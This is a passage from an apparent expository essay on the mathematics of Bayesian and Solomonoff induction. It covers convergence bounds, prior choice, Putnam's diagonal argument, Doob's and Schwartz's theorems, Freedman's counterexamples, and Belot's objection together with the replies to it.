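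If the environment is also deterministic, the probabilities that the learner gives to wrong digits add up to at most 69, and by the doubling argument the learner guesses the next digit wrongly at most 100 times. In either case, the bound does not limit when the errors happen. An environment might print a billion zeros before it prints a digit that a simpler hypothesis would get wrong.

### How far an unlucky learner can exceed the bound

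The figure of 69 is a limit on an average, and some sequences will lead to larger totals. Markov's inequality gives a crude limit for them. With 99 per cent probability, the total divergence is at most 100 times 69.3, or about 6,900. Lattimore and colleagues prove a stronger result:

with probability at least 1 − d, total divergence ≤ e × ln(6/d) × (ln(2/d) + ln(1/w))

This comes to about 1,300 for the 100-bit environment with d = 0.01. The total squared error never exceeds the total divergence, so the same limit applies to it.

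They also show that this limit can't be improved by much. In their example, the truth is a fair coin and the only rival is "always 1". Suppose the fair coin has a prior weight of 2^−100. Until the first 0 appears, the mixture assigns almost all its probability to the next digit being 1, and each forecast adds about 35 to the total divergence. One time in 64, the coin starts with six 1s, and the total reaches about 247 by the seventh forecast. The squared error in the same run is only about 3.5, since each forecast contributes one half.

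The limit is tighter for the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two sets of probabilities. Hutter reports that the total exceeds ln(1/w) by more than c with probability at most e^(−c/2). For the 100-bit environment, the total therefore has less than a one per cent chance of exceeding about 79.

### A low price in forecasts, but a useless floor

The lower bound on the posterior is much less informative for an environment like this one. With a prior weight of 2^−100 and d = 0.05, the posterior on the truth never falls below 4 × 10^−32 with probability at least 95 per cent, which is too low a bound to help identify the true hypothesis.

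The two results differ so much because the floor is proportional to the weight, while the error bound depends on its logarithm. A learner that forecasts poorly is usually also gaining evidence for the truth. A hundred doublings of the posterior raise a weight of 2^−100 to one, so poor forecasts cannot go on for long.

But the posterior only rises when the true hypothesis assigns the data a higher probability than its rivals do. Suppose an environment tosses a fair coin for every digit, except that 80 digits after the first thousand always form the same string. Suppose also that the shortest program for this environment is 100 bits long, that the shortest program for a coin that is fair for every digit is 10 bits long, and that there are no other hypotheses. For the first thousand digits, the odds against the truth are 2^90 to 1, yet the learner's forecasts are exactly right, because both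 hypotheses assign each outcome a probability of one half.

Each of the 80 digits in the fixed string then doubles the odds in favour of the truth, which leaves them at about 1 to 1,000. The learner gives each of these digits a probability of about one half when it should have been certain, so its total squared error is about 40. From then on the two hypotheses agree again, so the learner's forecasts are practically perfect and the posterior probability of the truth stays at about 0.1 per cent forever.

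### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so each universal language gives a different version of Solomonoff's prior. The usual defence is that a program written in one universal language can be run in any other with a translator. If a translator between two languages takes 1,000 bits in either direction, the shortest programs for any hypothesis differ in length by at most about 1,000 bits, and the two error bounds differ by at most 693. In any computable environment, the forecasts from both priors almost surely converge to the truth.

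Until there is enough data to outweigh the constant factor between them, two versions of the prior can disagree about almost anything. Suppose a learner has seen fifty 1s. In most languages, "always 1" has a shorter program than "fifty 1s and then only 0s". But someone could design a language in which the second program takes 2 bits and the first takes 20, and a learner using it would be almost certain that the next digit is a 0. Sterkenburg points out that the ratio between the probabilities two versions of the prior assign to a fixed sequence can be any number.

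Hutter nevertheless calls the prior "essentially unique", and in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction* argues that weights of 2^−K are the best choice. Any other weights that a short program can compute are larger than these by at most a constant factor, so they could lower the error bound only slightly. This is a good reason to prefer 2^−K to weights that shrink faster, but K depends on the language, and the argument doesn't determine which language to use.

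Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains the prior's success at all. Any computable choice of positive weights over the same list gives one of Solomonoff's priors for some programming language. The forecasts converge because of dominance, which requires only that every weight be positive. A preference for short programs affects how soon the forecasts become good, as does the choice of language.

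### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam required a method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements.

Given any computable predictor, the proof constructs a sequence one digit at a time. Each step calculates the predictor's probabilities for the next digit and chooses a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. But the predictor never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half, so its forecasts never converge to the truth.

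For example, suppose the predictor forecasts a 1 with probability (number of 1s so far + 1) ÷ (number of digits so far + 2). Its first forecast is one half, and if ties go to 0, the first digit is a 0. The forecast for a 1 then falls to one third, so the second digit is a 1, which brings the forecast back to one half. The sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. A programmer could add a rule for alternating digits, but the new predictor would also be computable, so the same construction would produce another sequence that defeats it.

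The argument shows that a Bayesian learner with a computable mixture must give some computable environment a prior weight of zero, so its prior has no grain of truth for that environment. Suppose the sequence built against the mixture has prior weight w. The mixture gives each digit of this sequence a probability of at most one half, so it gives the first n digits a probability of at most 2^−n. By dominance, it also gives them a probability of at least w. So w is at most 2^−n for every n, and must be zero.

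A program may only be able to approximate a probability, and then it can't always determine whether the probability is above or below one half. Hutter's 2005 paper deals with this by choosing a digit whose probability is at most slightly more than one half. The mixture's probability for the sequence still shrinks to zero, so the conclusion is the same.

### Why Solomonoff's predictor is out of reach

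Solomonoff's prior escapes the argument because no program can compute it. A simple mixture over all computable hypotheses would need a list of exactly those programs that never stall, and no program can generate that list. In the early 1970s, Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's idea rigorous by including the programs that stall. A program can generate this longer list and approximate M(x) from below by running more and more of the listed programs for longer and longer.

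The forecasts are harder to approximate, because each one is a ratio of two such numbers, and the ratio can move either way as both numbers rise. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate the forecasts even from below. If one could, another program could use it to print 1s until the approximation showed that the forecast for another 1 had passed one half, then print a 0, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, yet the forecasts would keep failing on it, which contradicts the fact that Solomonoff's predictor converges on every computable sequence. A program can at best produce estimates that converge to the right forecast, with no way to tell how close the current estimate is.

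Sterkenburg separates two reasons for calling such a predictor universal. One is that it converges in every computable environment. This requires the world to be computable, which is a strong assumption, although Hutter considers it weak because all valid physical theories are computable to any desired precision. The other reason needs no assumption about the world. On any sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any predictor on its list by at most ln(1/w), where w is that predictor's prior weight. Even in an incomputable world, no computable method could do much better than the mixture. But this argument is limited to methods that people could carry out, and the mixture isn't one of them.

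Defenders reply that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his predictor could serve as a "gold standard" for induction. In practice, one can limit the length and running time of the programs, and relax the limits as computers improve. Sterkenburg answers that this advice rules out almost nothing, because any computable method counts as an approximation in some language with some limits, and that every approximation loses the universal convergence that made the ideal attractive. Sterkenburg also cites Sven Neth's dilemma, in which defenders appeal to approximation when critics object that the prior is incomputable, and to long-run convergence when critics object that it depends on the language. Defenders can't rely on both replies, because two computable approximations need not converge to the same forecasts.

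The objections count against the claim to universality, but they don't affect the error bound. A learner could give equal weight to a million programs that are all certain to finish on time. If one of them is true, the learner's expected total squared error is at most ln(1,000,000), or about 14, but there is no assurance that one of them is true.

The list can also be much longer than a million. Leshem (2026), in *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor*, considers all predictors that use only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. Such predictors always finish, though some would take an astronomically long time, and a program can list them all. Leshem constructs a computable predictor that adds them gradually and weights them by past performance. On every sequence, its average loss is eventually no worse than that of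 any predictor on the list. By the diagonal argument, the combined predictor cannot itself be on the list. Leshem also constructs a computable sequence on which every listed predictor does no better than guessing in the long run, while the average loss of a version of the combined predictor tends to zero.

### When only part of the sequence follows a rule

Solomonoff's bound requires a computable rule for the whole sequence. Sometimes a computable rule determines only some of the digits, as when every digit in an even position repeats the digit before it and the other digits are arbitrary. Earlier work had shown that the errors in forecasting the determined digits tend to zero. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) shows that the sum of these errors can still be infinite, although the sum of their squares is always finite.

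The question of whether the sun will always rise illustrates this. If a 0 stands for each sunrise, a learner who sees only 0s eventually becomes almost certain that they will continue forever. Suppose the learner also receives an unrelated digit from a black box every day. For some streams of extra digits, the learner still becomes almost certain of a sunrise on each following day, but the product of these probabilities over all future days is zero. No program can generate such a stream, and any computable environment has probability zero of producing one.

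The same paper has a more encouraging result for classification. A program that tells colour films from black-and-white ones could be quite short, but a complete hypothesis would also have to predict the films themselves, so the hypothesis would have a tiny prior weight and Solomonoff's bound would be very weak. Bauwens and Kuznetsov bound the sum of squared errors for the labels alone. If the classifier runs within a fixed time limit, their bound depends on the length of its program, not on how complicated the films are.

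### Random sequences on which the forecasts never settle

Solomonoff's convergence result holds with probability 1, but it doesn't identify the exceptions. A natural guess is that they all have some regularity that a random sequence would lack. In 1966 the logician Per Martin-Löf defined a random sequence precisely, as one that passes every effective statistical test. By Levin's equivalent definition, a sequence is random relative to a computable hypothesis t if M(x) ÷ t(x) stays below some fixed number for every initial segment x.

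The posterior on t is proportional to t(x) ÷ M(x), so the sequences that meet Levin's definition are exactly those on which t keeps its probability. If t is true, the environment produces such a sequence with probability 1.

*On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) showed that, for some versions of Solomonoff's prior, the forecasts fail to converge to the truth on some random sequences. A standard textbook had claimed that they converge on every random sequence, and *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability* (Hutter, 2003) had asked whether this was correct.

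In their construction the truth is a fair coin. They set the nth digit of a sequence to 0 if M assigns a probability of at most 2^−n to the previous digits followed by a 0, and to 1 otherwise. M then never gives the first n digits a higher probability than the fair coin does, so the sequence is random. No program can compute this sequence, but a program can approach it from one side. As its estimates of M rise, its estimate of the sequence can only move later in dictionary order.

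Hutter and Muchnik use these estimates to define a hypothesis that gives zero probability to anything later in dictionary order than the sequence. Wherever the sequence has a 0 followed by a 1, this hypothesis gives the 0 probability one. Their new prior puts eight ninths of its weight on this hypothesis and one ninth on M. It still dominates everything on Solomonoff's list, but it gives each of those 0s a probability of at least two thirds, when the true probability is one half. Those 0s make up at least a fixed fraction of all positions.

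This doesn't contradict Solomonoff's theorem, because a fair coin has probability zero of producing that particular sequence. On that sequence, the posterior on the fair coin stays above a positive number but never stops fluctuating, so the forecasts fail to converge even though the true hypothesis keeps its probability. Lattimore and Hutter later extended the result in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, proving that no universal mixture converges on every random sequence. Convergence fails because these mixtures include programs that stall. Hutter and Muchnik show that a mixture over computable hypotheses alone does converge on all random sequences, but no program can approximate that mixture even in the limit.

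Randomness and good forecasts correspond more closely for learners that a computer could run. *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2026) studies weak merging, in which two forecasters come to agree about the next observation but not necessarily about the whole future. It considers a computable truth and all computable forecasters whose expected total divergence from it is finite, where the truth and the forecasters all give every finite sequence positive probability. A sequence is random in Martin-Löf's sense exactly when the total divergence along it is finite for every such forecaster.

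A computable mixture with a grain of truth meets their condition because its expected total divergence is at most ln(1/w). Its forecasts therefore converge on every random sequence, without exceptions like those Hutter and Muchnik found. The theorem does not cover Solomonoff's predictor, which is not computable. Huttegger and colleagues note that nobody has yet found a notion of randomness that picks out exactly the sequences on which that predictor's forecasts converge.

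## A continuum of hypotheses, each with prior probability zero

Because prior weights sum to one, a prior can give positive weight only to hypotheses that fit on a numbered list, and the possible biases of a coin do not. For any such list of numbers between 0 and 1, we can cover the first number with an interval of width 0.0005, the second with an interval half as wide, and so on. The intervals have a total width of 0.001, so at least 99.9 per cent of the range is uncovered and therefore missing from the list. If a learner wants to allow for every bias, the true bias will therefore usually have a prior probability of exactly zero.

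The retention proof does not apply when the true hypothesis has prior probability zero, because the reciprocal of its posterior probability is infinite from the start. The posterior may still concentrate on every small neighbourhood of the truth.

### Fifty heads in a hundred tosses

Suppose a learner has a uniform prior over the bias of a coin, so that the probability of any range of biases equals its width. The coin lands heads in 50 of 100 tosses. A fair coin gives exactly 50 heads with probability 0.0796. Under the uniform prior, every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so 50 heads has probability 1/101. The first probability is about 8.04 times the second, and this ratio is the posterior density at a bias of 0.5.

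A density is probability per unit of width. The range from 0.499 to 0.501 has a width of 0.002 and a posterior probability of about 0.016. The single value 0.5 has no width, so its posterior probability is zero.

A second learner puts half of the prior on a bias of exactly 0.5 and spreads the other half uniformly over the possible biases. The odds that the coin is fair start at 1 to 1, and the data multiply them by 8.04, so the posterior probability that the coin is fair is 0.89.

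| Data | Uniform prior: density at 0.5 | Uniform prior: probability of exactly 0.5 | Uniform prior: probability of 0.49 to 0.51 | Half the prior on 0.5: probability of exactly 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 heads in 100 | 8.0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| 5,000 heads in 10,000 | 80 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

If the coin is fair, both learners' probability will concentrate around 0.5, but the first learner will always give exactly 0.5 a probability of zero. The second learner's extra weight on 0.5 is a disadvantage when the coin is biased. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the second learner still gives a fair coin a probability of 0.52.

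The first learner also does not achieve the strong form of merging. If the coin is fair, half of the tosses will land heads in the long run with probability 1, but the uniform mixture gives this event probability zero, so the theorem by Blackwell and Dubins does not apply. Forecasts of the next toss still approach one half, because they equal (heads + 1) ÷ (tosses + 2). With a grain of truth, dominance would limit the ratio of the truth's probability for the data to the mixture's. Here that ratio is 8 after 100 tosses and 80 after 10,000, and it keeps growing roughly with the square root of the number of tosses. The learner's excess total log loss is the logarithm of this ratio, so it has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly, from 2.1 to 4.4 in the table.

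### Doob's theorem and the step it does not allow

In 1949 Joseph Doob proved that the posterior concentrates around the true hypothesis, except possibly when the truth lies in a set to which the learner's prior gives probability zero. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof for independent and identically distributed observations. Apart from technical conditions, the theorem requires only that any two hypotheses give different probabilities to some event.

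The proof treats the true hypothesis as a random draw from the learner's prior, with the data then generated from that hypothesis. Under this assumption, the learner's posterior probability for any region of hypotheses, such as biases between 0.4 and 0.6, is a martingale. It stays between 0 and 1, so it almost surely converges, and its limit is the probability of the region given the infinite sequence of data. The long-run frequencies in that sequence determine the true hypothesis, so the limit is 1 if the truth lies in the region and 0 if it does not.

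This shows that the average of s(h) under the prior is 1, where s(h) is the probability that the posterior concentrates on h when h is true. Since s(h) cannot exceed 1, it must equal 1 except on a set of hypotheses with total prior probability zero.

On a countable list where every hypothesis has positive weight, that exceptional set is empty, since failure on even one hypothesis would bring the average below 1. In a continuum, s(0.5) could be 0 and the average would still be 1. The learner may be certain of succeeding for almost every bias, but it cannot infer that it will succeed if the bias is 0.5. In an extreme case, the prior puts all its probability on a bias of one third. Doob's theorem still holds, but the learner will always be wrong about a coin with any other bias.

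Miller answers that a badly chosen prior is a poor reason to dismiss the theorem. If the hypotheses have finitely many parameters and the prior density is positive everywhere, the exceptional set has zero length, area or volume. But the criticism still holds for any given point, and the exceptional set can be very large when there are infinitely many parameters. According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), Doob's result may be all a Bayesian needs, but a frequentist demands more, because frequentists judge a method by how it performs under each fixed truth.

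The exceptional set is not a problem for coins and dice. Freedman proved in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) that with finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior concentrates on the truth exactly when the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it. The uniform prior meets this condition for every bias, including 0.5. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities* (1990) shows that for a die with any finite number of sides, if the prior gives uniformly positive probability to all reasonable sets of hypotheses, the posterior gathers around the observed proportions on every sequence of throws, without even a probability-zero set of exceptions.

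### Freedman's wrong answer on the whole numbers

The same condition is not enough when the observations can be any whole number. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, describe an example Freedman constructed in 1963. The truth is a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, which by the usual convention describes the number of attempts until the first success when each attempt succeeds with probability 1/4. The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this truth, meaning every set of hypotheses that nearly match its probabilities for some finite group of numbers. Yet the posterior almost surely concentrates on the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

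A simple prior can have these two properties. For each k, "cut at k" is the true distribution restricted to the numbers from 1 to k, with its probabilities rescaled to add up to one. Its prior weight is 2^(−2^k), which is 1/4 for k = 1, 1/16 for k = 2, 1/256 for k = 3 and 1/65,536 for k = 4. The remaining weight, about 0.68, goes to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. When k is large, "cut at k" is almost the same as the truth, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive probability.

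But the first observation above k falsifies "cut at k". Among 100 observations the largest is typically about 18, and the hypotheses it doesn't falsify have a combined weight below 10^(−78,000). They fit the data better than the wrong geometric distribution does, typically by a factor of around 10^95, but that is far too little to make up for their low weight. As more data arrive, the largest observation keeps rising, and the combined weight of the remaining hypotheses shrinks much faster than their advantage in fit grows. The learner ends up giving the number 1 a probability of 3/4, even though it appears in only a quarter of the observations.

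If the prior had also put 10^(−12) on the truth itself, the truth would almost certainly be far more probable than its rivals after 100 observations. Putting positive probability on the truth, however small, therefore protects it more than putting positive probability on every neighbourhood of it.

Freedman showed that the learner can converge in this way to any wrong distribution, provided that the true distribution gives positive probability to infinitely many numbers. At any stage the learner has seen only finitely many numbers, but each hypothesis also assigns probabilities to all the larger ones. Strong enough prior beliefs about those larger numbers can outweigh all the data seen so far.

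Freedman also found priors that avoid the problem. One method treats the total probability as a stick of length one. The probability of 1 is a random fraction of the stick, the probability of 2 is a random fraction of what is left, and so on, with each fraction independent of the others. Learning each fraction is then a separate coin problem. For instance, the fraction for 5 is the probability that an observation is 5 given that it is at least 5, and the learner's prior opinions about larger numbers don't affect the estimate of that fraction. If the prior on each fraction is uniform, the posterior concentrates on the truth, whatever it is.

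Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, showed that mixing such a prior with a positive weight on one hypothesis can destroy this good behaviour. The weight protects that hypothesis if it is true, but can draw the posterior away from the truth if another hypothesis is true.

### A prior that statisticians had recommended

Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians tended to reply that nobody would use a prior like Freedman's. Their 1986 paper therefore examined a prior that a practising statistician had proposed for an ordinary problem, estimating the centre of a set of measurements. Each measurement is the unknown centre plus an error, and the errors come from an unknown distribution that is symmetric around zero. The prior for the centre is a normal distribution. The prior for the error distribution is a symmetric version of the Dirichlet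 prior, a standard choice for unknown distributions. It is built around a Cauchy distribution, which has a single peak and very heavy tails.

Suppose the true centre is 0. For some error distributions, the estimate from a large sample is near either γ or −γ, each with probability about one half, where γ is a fixed nonzero number. The mean or median of the measurements would converge to 0.

The estimate goes wrong because, for these error distributions, it behaves almost as if the errors were known to be Cauchy. Suppose for simplicity that the measurements are 2 and −2 equally often. A Cauchy distribution centred at 0 gives both values a moderate probability. One centred at √3 (about 1.73) gives 2 a much higher probability and −2 a lower one. Overall it fits better: its likelihood relative to the one centred at 0 grows by a factor of 1.25 per measurement, so after 100 measurements it is about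 five billion times as large. By symmetry, −√3 fits as well as √3, so chance fluctuations decide which is ahead. Diaconis and Freedman smooth this two-valued distribution into a density with three peaks, the tallest at 0.

The failure occurs only when the true density has such an unusual shape. If the density rises steadily to a single peak and then falls, the estimate converges to the right centre. Diaconis and Freedman nevertheless warn that in problems with many unknowns, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". They accept that someone with a sharply defined prior can ignore failures to which that prior gives probability zero. But most people choose the details of a prior for convenience, and these details can decide the outcome. Diaconis and Freedman suggest testing a prior on imaginary data before adopting it, and changing it if the posterior looks unreasonable.

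### Schwartz's condition

Positive probability on every ordinary neighbourhood is too weak a condition because Bayes's rule multiplies likelihoods. A hypothesis may give nearly the right probability to every event and still lose much of its own probability whenever an observation falls where it assigned almost none. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures this loss per observation. In the whole-number example, every "cut at k" has an infinite divergence from the truth, however close its probabilities are to the true ones.

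Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, gives an example where the divergences are finite. The truth is uniform between 0 and 1. Each rival, labelled by a small number g, is close to uniform except for a gap between 0 and g, where its density is only about e^(−1/g). An observation falls in the gap with probability g, and when it does, it lowers the rival's log-likelihood by about 1/g. The average reduction is therefore about 1 per observation, however narrow the gap is. Rivals with wider gaps are further from the truth in the ordinary sense but have slightly smaller divergences. If the prior gives extremely little probability to narrow gaps, the posterior stays away from the truth. Under a uniform prior over g, the posterior approaches the truth, because the prior gives enough probability to gaps so narrow that no observation has yet fallen in them.

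Schwartz's remedy is to require positive prior probability on every Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood of the truth. Each such neighbourhood is the set of hypotheses whose divergence from the truth is below some small positive number ε. The theorem also requires a sequence of statistical tests that distinguish the truth from all hypotheses outside a given ordinary neighbourhood, with error rates that shrink uniformly as data accumulate.

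The proof compares the average likelihoods of two groups of hypotheses, relative to the likelihood of the truth. For the hypotheses outside the neighbourhood, the tests ensure that this average falls at least as fast as e^(−rn) for some positive r, where n is the number of observations. For the hypotheses in the Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood, it falls no faster than about e^(−εn). Since ε can be smaller than r, the second group eventually outweighs the first by any factor, whatever positive prior probabilities the two groups had.

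Suppose exactly half of the coin's tosses land heads. The average natural log-likelihood per toss is at most 0.0050 below a fair coin's for biases between 0.45 and 0.55, and at least 0.0204 below it for biases outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Under a uniform prior, the outer group starts with eight times the probability of the inner one. After 1,000 tosses, the odds of the outer group against the inner one are at most 8 × e^(−15.4), or less than two in a million. The exact true bias has prior probability zero, so this result depends on the biases near it.

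Another of Schwartz's examples shows why the tests matter. Labels run from 1 up to but not including 2. Label 1 stands for the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and any other label θ stands for the one between 0 and 2/θ. Suppose label 1 is true and the prior is uniform over the labels. Labels just below 2 describe almost the same distribution as label 1, so every Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability. But no series of tests can reliably separate label 1 from all of them, and the posterior concentrates near 2. The learner's forecasts are nearly right, but its estimate of the label is at the wrong end of the range. Moving half of the prior probability onto label 1 fixes the estimate and gives that label a posterior probability of 0.98 after 100 observations.

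*Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) describes Schwartz's approach as an improvement on Doob's theorem because it guarantees concentration at every point that meets the conditions. Many results about models with infinitely many parameters now build on Schwartz's approach.

Models with finitely many parameters seldom fail in this way. Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025), in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*, start from the fact that Schwartz's divergence condition alone makes the posterior concentrate on hypotheses whose cumulative probabilities (the chances that an observation falls below any given value) are nearly correct. Such a hypothesis can still have the wrong density. For example, a density on the interval from 0 to 1 that swings from 0 to 2 and back a hundred times has cumulative probabilities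 within 0.0016 of the uniform distribution's.

They show that, under this condition, the posterior can miss the true parameter only if other parameters, far from the true one, have cumulative probabilities that come arbitrarily close to the true ones. Ruling this out is enough to make the posterior concentrate around the true parameter, even in some models where maximum likelihood estimation fails. The posterior can go wrong only if the model contains densities that oscillate ever faster and balance exactly around the true density. In a model with finitely many parameters, someone would have to know the truth in advance to arrange this, but models with infinitely many parameters are flexible enough for it to happen almost anywhere.

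### Belot's objection

Doob's theorem implies that a Bayesian learner's prior gives probability zero to the set of truths the learner would fail to learn, so the learner must be certain of success before seeing any data. In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) argues that this certainty is arrogant because failure can be the typical outcome.

In Belot's main example, a learner sees an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time and must judge whether the whole sequence belongs to a set R. Let R be the set of sequences that eventually repeat one block forever. R is countable, and every finite string of digits can be extended to a sequence in R or to one outside it. The learner succeeds if its probability for R eventually stays at or above one half when the sequence is in R, and eventually stays below one half when it is not.

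Suppose the learner gives half of its prior probability to a fair coin and splits the other half among the members of R, with nine tenths of that half going to the first, nine hundredths to the second, and so on. Every member of R then has positive prior probability, so the learner succeeds whenever the sequence is in R. It also succeeds with probability 1 if a fair coin produces the digits.

But an adversary can keep this learner changing its mind forever. The adversary first chooses each digit to contradict the member of R that is currently most probable. Every such digit cuts R's share of the probability by a factor of at least nine and the fair coin's share only by half, so the learner's probability for R soon falls below one half. The adversary then follows a member of R that still fits the data until the learner's probability for R rises above one half, and repeats the two steps without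 end. The finished sequence is not in R, because the learner would have succeeded if it were.

Belot calls a prior open-minded about R if every finite run of digits can be continued in one way that raises the probability of R to at least one half and in another that lowers it below one half. Every open-minded prior fails in the same way on a set of sequences that is large in a topological sense. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite run of digits can be extended so that no sequence beginning with the extended run is in the set. A countable union of nowhere dense sets is called meagre, and topologists treat meagre sets as negligible. If two players take turns adding blocks of digits to a sequence, the second can use each turn to bring the learner's probability for R to at least one half and then back below it, whatever the first player does. The sequences on which the learner's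 probability eventually stops crossing one half therefore form a meagre set, although the learner gives that set probability 1.

Freedman's whole-number problem has the same feature. Most priors, in the topological sense, give positive probability to every neighbourhood of every possible truth, but the posterior concentrates on the truth only if the truth lies in a meagre set.

Belot objects that Bayesians are not allowed to admit any chance of failure. The failure itself is not the objection, since any other open-minded method would fail on typical sequences too. Belot also finds it implausible to reply that rationality forbids open-minded priors. For example, a sequence might record the motion of a physical system that may be chaotic or may be periodic in a very complicated way. It would be strange if rationality required some finite set of observations to settle the question for good.

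### Replies to Belot

Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), points out that every prior is closed-minded about some sets, because at most countably many sequences can have positive probability. Being open-minded about R is itself a commitment to certain possibilities. Closing one's mind can also be reasonable. Suppose a learner believes that a coin has some rational bias and gives each rational bias positive weight. After seeing one head and one tail, the learner is certain that the tosses will never settle into all heads or all tails, and nothing seems wrong with that certainty.

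Huttegger also denies that topology should constrain probability, because topology describes which sequences are close to each other, while probability describes reasonable degrees of belief. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018), in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, make this point more forcefully, arguing that Belot's topological standard is self-defeating because it requires extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. In a topologically typical sequence, the proportion of 1s never settles down, and comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. The second player in the game above could ensure this by adding ever longer blocks of 0s and 1s. A learner who treated meagre sets as negligible would therefore have to be certain that the proportion of 1s will never settle. This seems the most damaging reply to Belot, since it uses his own measure of size against his conclusion.

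Another reply keeps Belot's standard of modesty but changes the rules of probability. Elga (2015) notes in *Bayesian humility* that the argument has no force against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of countably many mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Without this rule, a learner could pick a whole number N at random so that each number has probability zero and N is certain to exceed any limit named in advance.

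Suppose the learner gives half of its prior to a fair coin and half to a machine that tosses a fair coin N times and then prints 0s forever. The two hypotheses give every finite run of digits the same probability, so the posterior on each stays at one half. The learner knows this from the start, so it can be certain that it will not converge to the truth.

Gong and colleagues, in the journal *Ergo*, object that proposals of this kind make learners deceptive to themselves instead of modest. The danger appears if we change the example so that the machine's coin lands 0 with probability 0.3 for the first N digits. If the machine is producing the digits, it will eventually print only 0s, and each one favours the fair coin by five to three. The learner therefore becomes certain, wrongly, that the digits come from the fair coin. It would become just as certain if the fair coin were producing them,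 so its certainty doesn't indicate which source is producing the digits. Giving up countable additivity thus permits humility, but it also permits a learner to expect that the evidence will make it certain of a falsehood.

Huttegger's own proposal concerns finite data, since people only ever see finitely many observations and an infinite sequence is an idealization of a very long finite one. A learner can answer any question about a finite sequence once it has seen all the digits, but no finite amount of data can settle questions such as whether an infinite sequence belongs to R. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger 2022) develops this idea with nonstandard probabilities, which distinguish between infinite hypotheses more finely than ordinary probabilities can. In a talk at the LSE, Huttegger explained that in this framework a learner expects convergence only for hypotheses that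 finite evidence can approximate. This concedes part of Belot's complaint, since the learner no longer has to expect success on every question.

### Which truths the learner finds

Doob's theorem leaves open which truths are in the exceptional set. *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2026) gives a partial answer for priors that a program can compute. It applies Claus Schnorr's definition of randomness to the true hypothesis instead of the data. A Schnorr test is a computable sequence of sets of hypotheses. A program can calculate each set's prior probability, which is at most 2^(−n) for the nth set. A hypothesis is Schnorr random if every such test has at least one set that does not contain it.

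If the data reveal the truth through something like long-run frequencies, the learner finds every Schnorr random truth. That is, for any region of hypotheses that a program can gradually list and whose prior probability it can calculate, the region's posterior probability almost surely tends to 1 if the truth is in it and to 0 otherwise. Conversely, for any truth that is not Schnorr random, the learner fails in some model that meets the paper's conditions, although the proof changes the model a great deal to achieve this.

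Under a uniform prior, a bias that a program can calculate, such as 0.5, is not Schnorr random, because a program can enclose it in ever narrower intervals. The learner in the coin example still finds a bias of 0.5, because Freedman's result for finitely many outcomes covers every bias.

That result is not available on the whole numbers. Huttegger and colleagues show that near any prior and any truth, there are a computable prior and a computable truth such that a learner with that prior fails to find that truth, although it finds every truth that is Schnorr random for the prior. Such a truth could have been on a countable list like Solomonoff's. If the learner had moved even a tiny part of its prior probability onto it, the retention proof would have applied.

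## An agent whose actions decide what it sees

So far the learner has only watched. An agent also acts, and its actions affect what it sees next. A driver who never takes the side road gets no data about it. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies such agents, divides the interaction into rounds. In each round the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's probability of taking each action after every possible history of actions and percepts. A hypothesis now gives the probability of each percept after every history and action, but not the probabilities of the actions themselves.

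### Why the agent's own choices cancel

The probability of a whole history is a long product in which the policy's probabilities alternate with the environment's. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, sort the factors into two groups:

probability of the history = (product of the policy's probabilities for the actions) × (product of the hypothesis's probabilities for the percepts)

The first group is the same for every hypothesis, because the agent follows the same policy whichever hypothesis is true. Bayes's rule divides the likelihood of a hypothesis by the mixture's probability of the data. The first group appears in both, so it cancels.

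For example, suppose two hypotheses start with even odds. One gives the left button a 0.8 probability of paying out, and the other gives it 0.4. An agent that presses left one time in ten does so and gets a payout. The two hypotheses give this history probabilities of 0.1 × 0.8 and 0.1 × 0.4, so the odds become 2 to 1. If the agent pressed left nine times in ten, the odds would still become 2 to 1. (The cancellation would fail if an engineer who already knew which buttons worked were choosing the actions, since the engineer's choices would then be evidence.)

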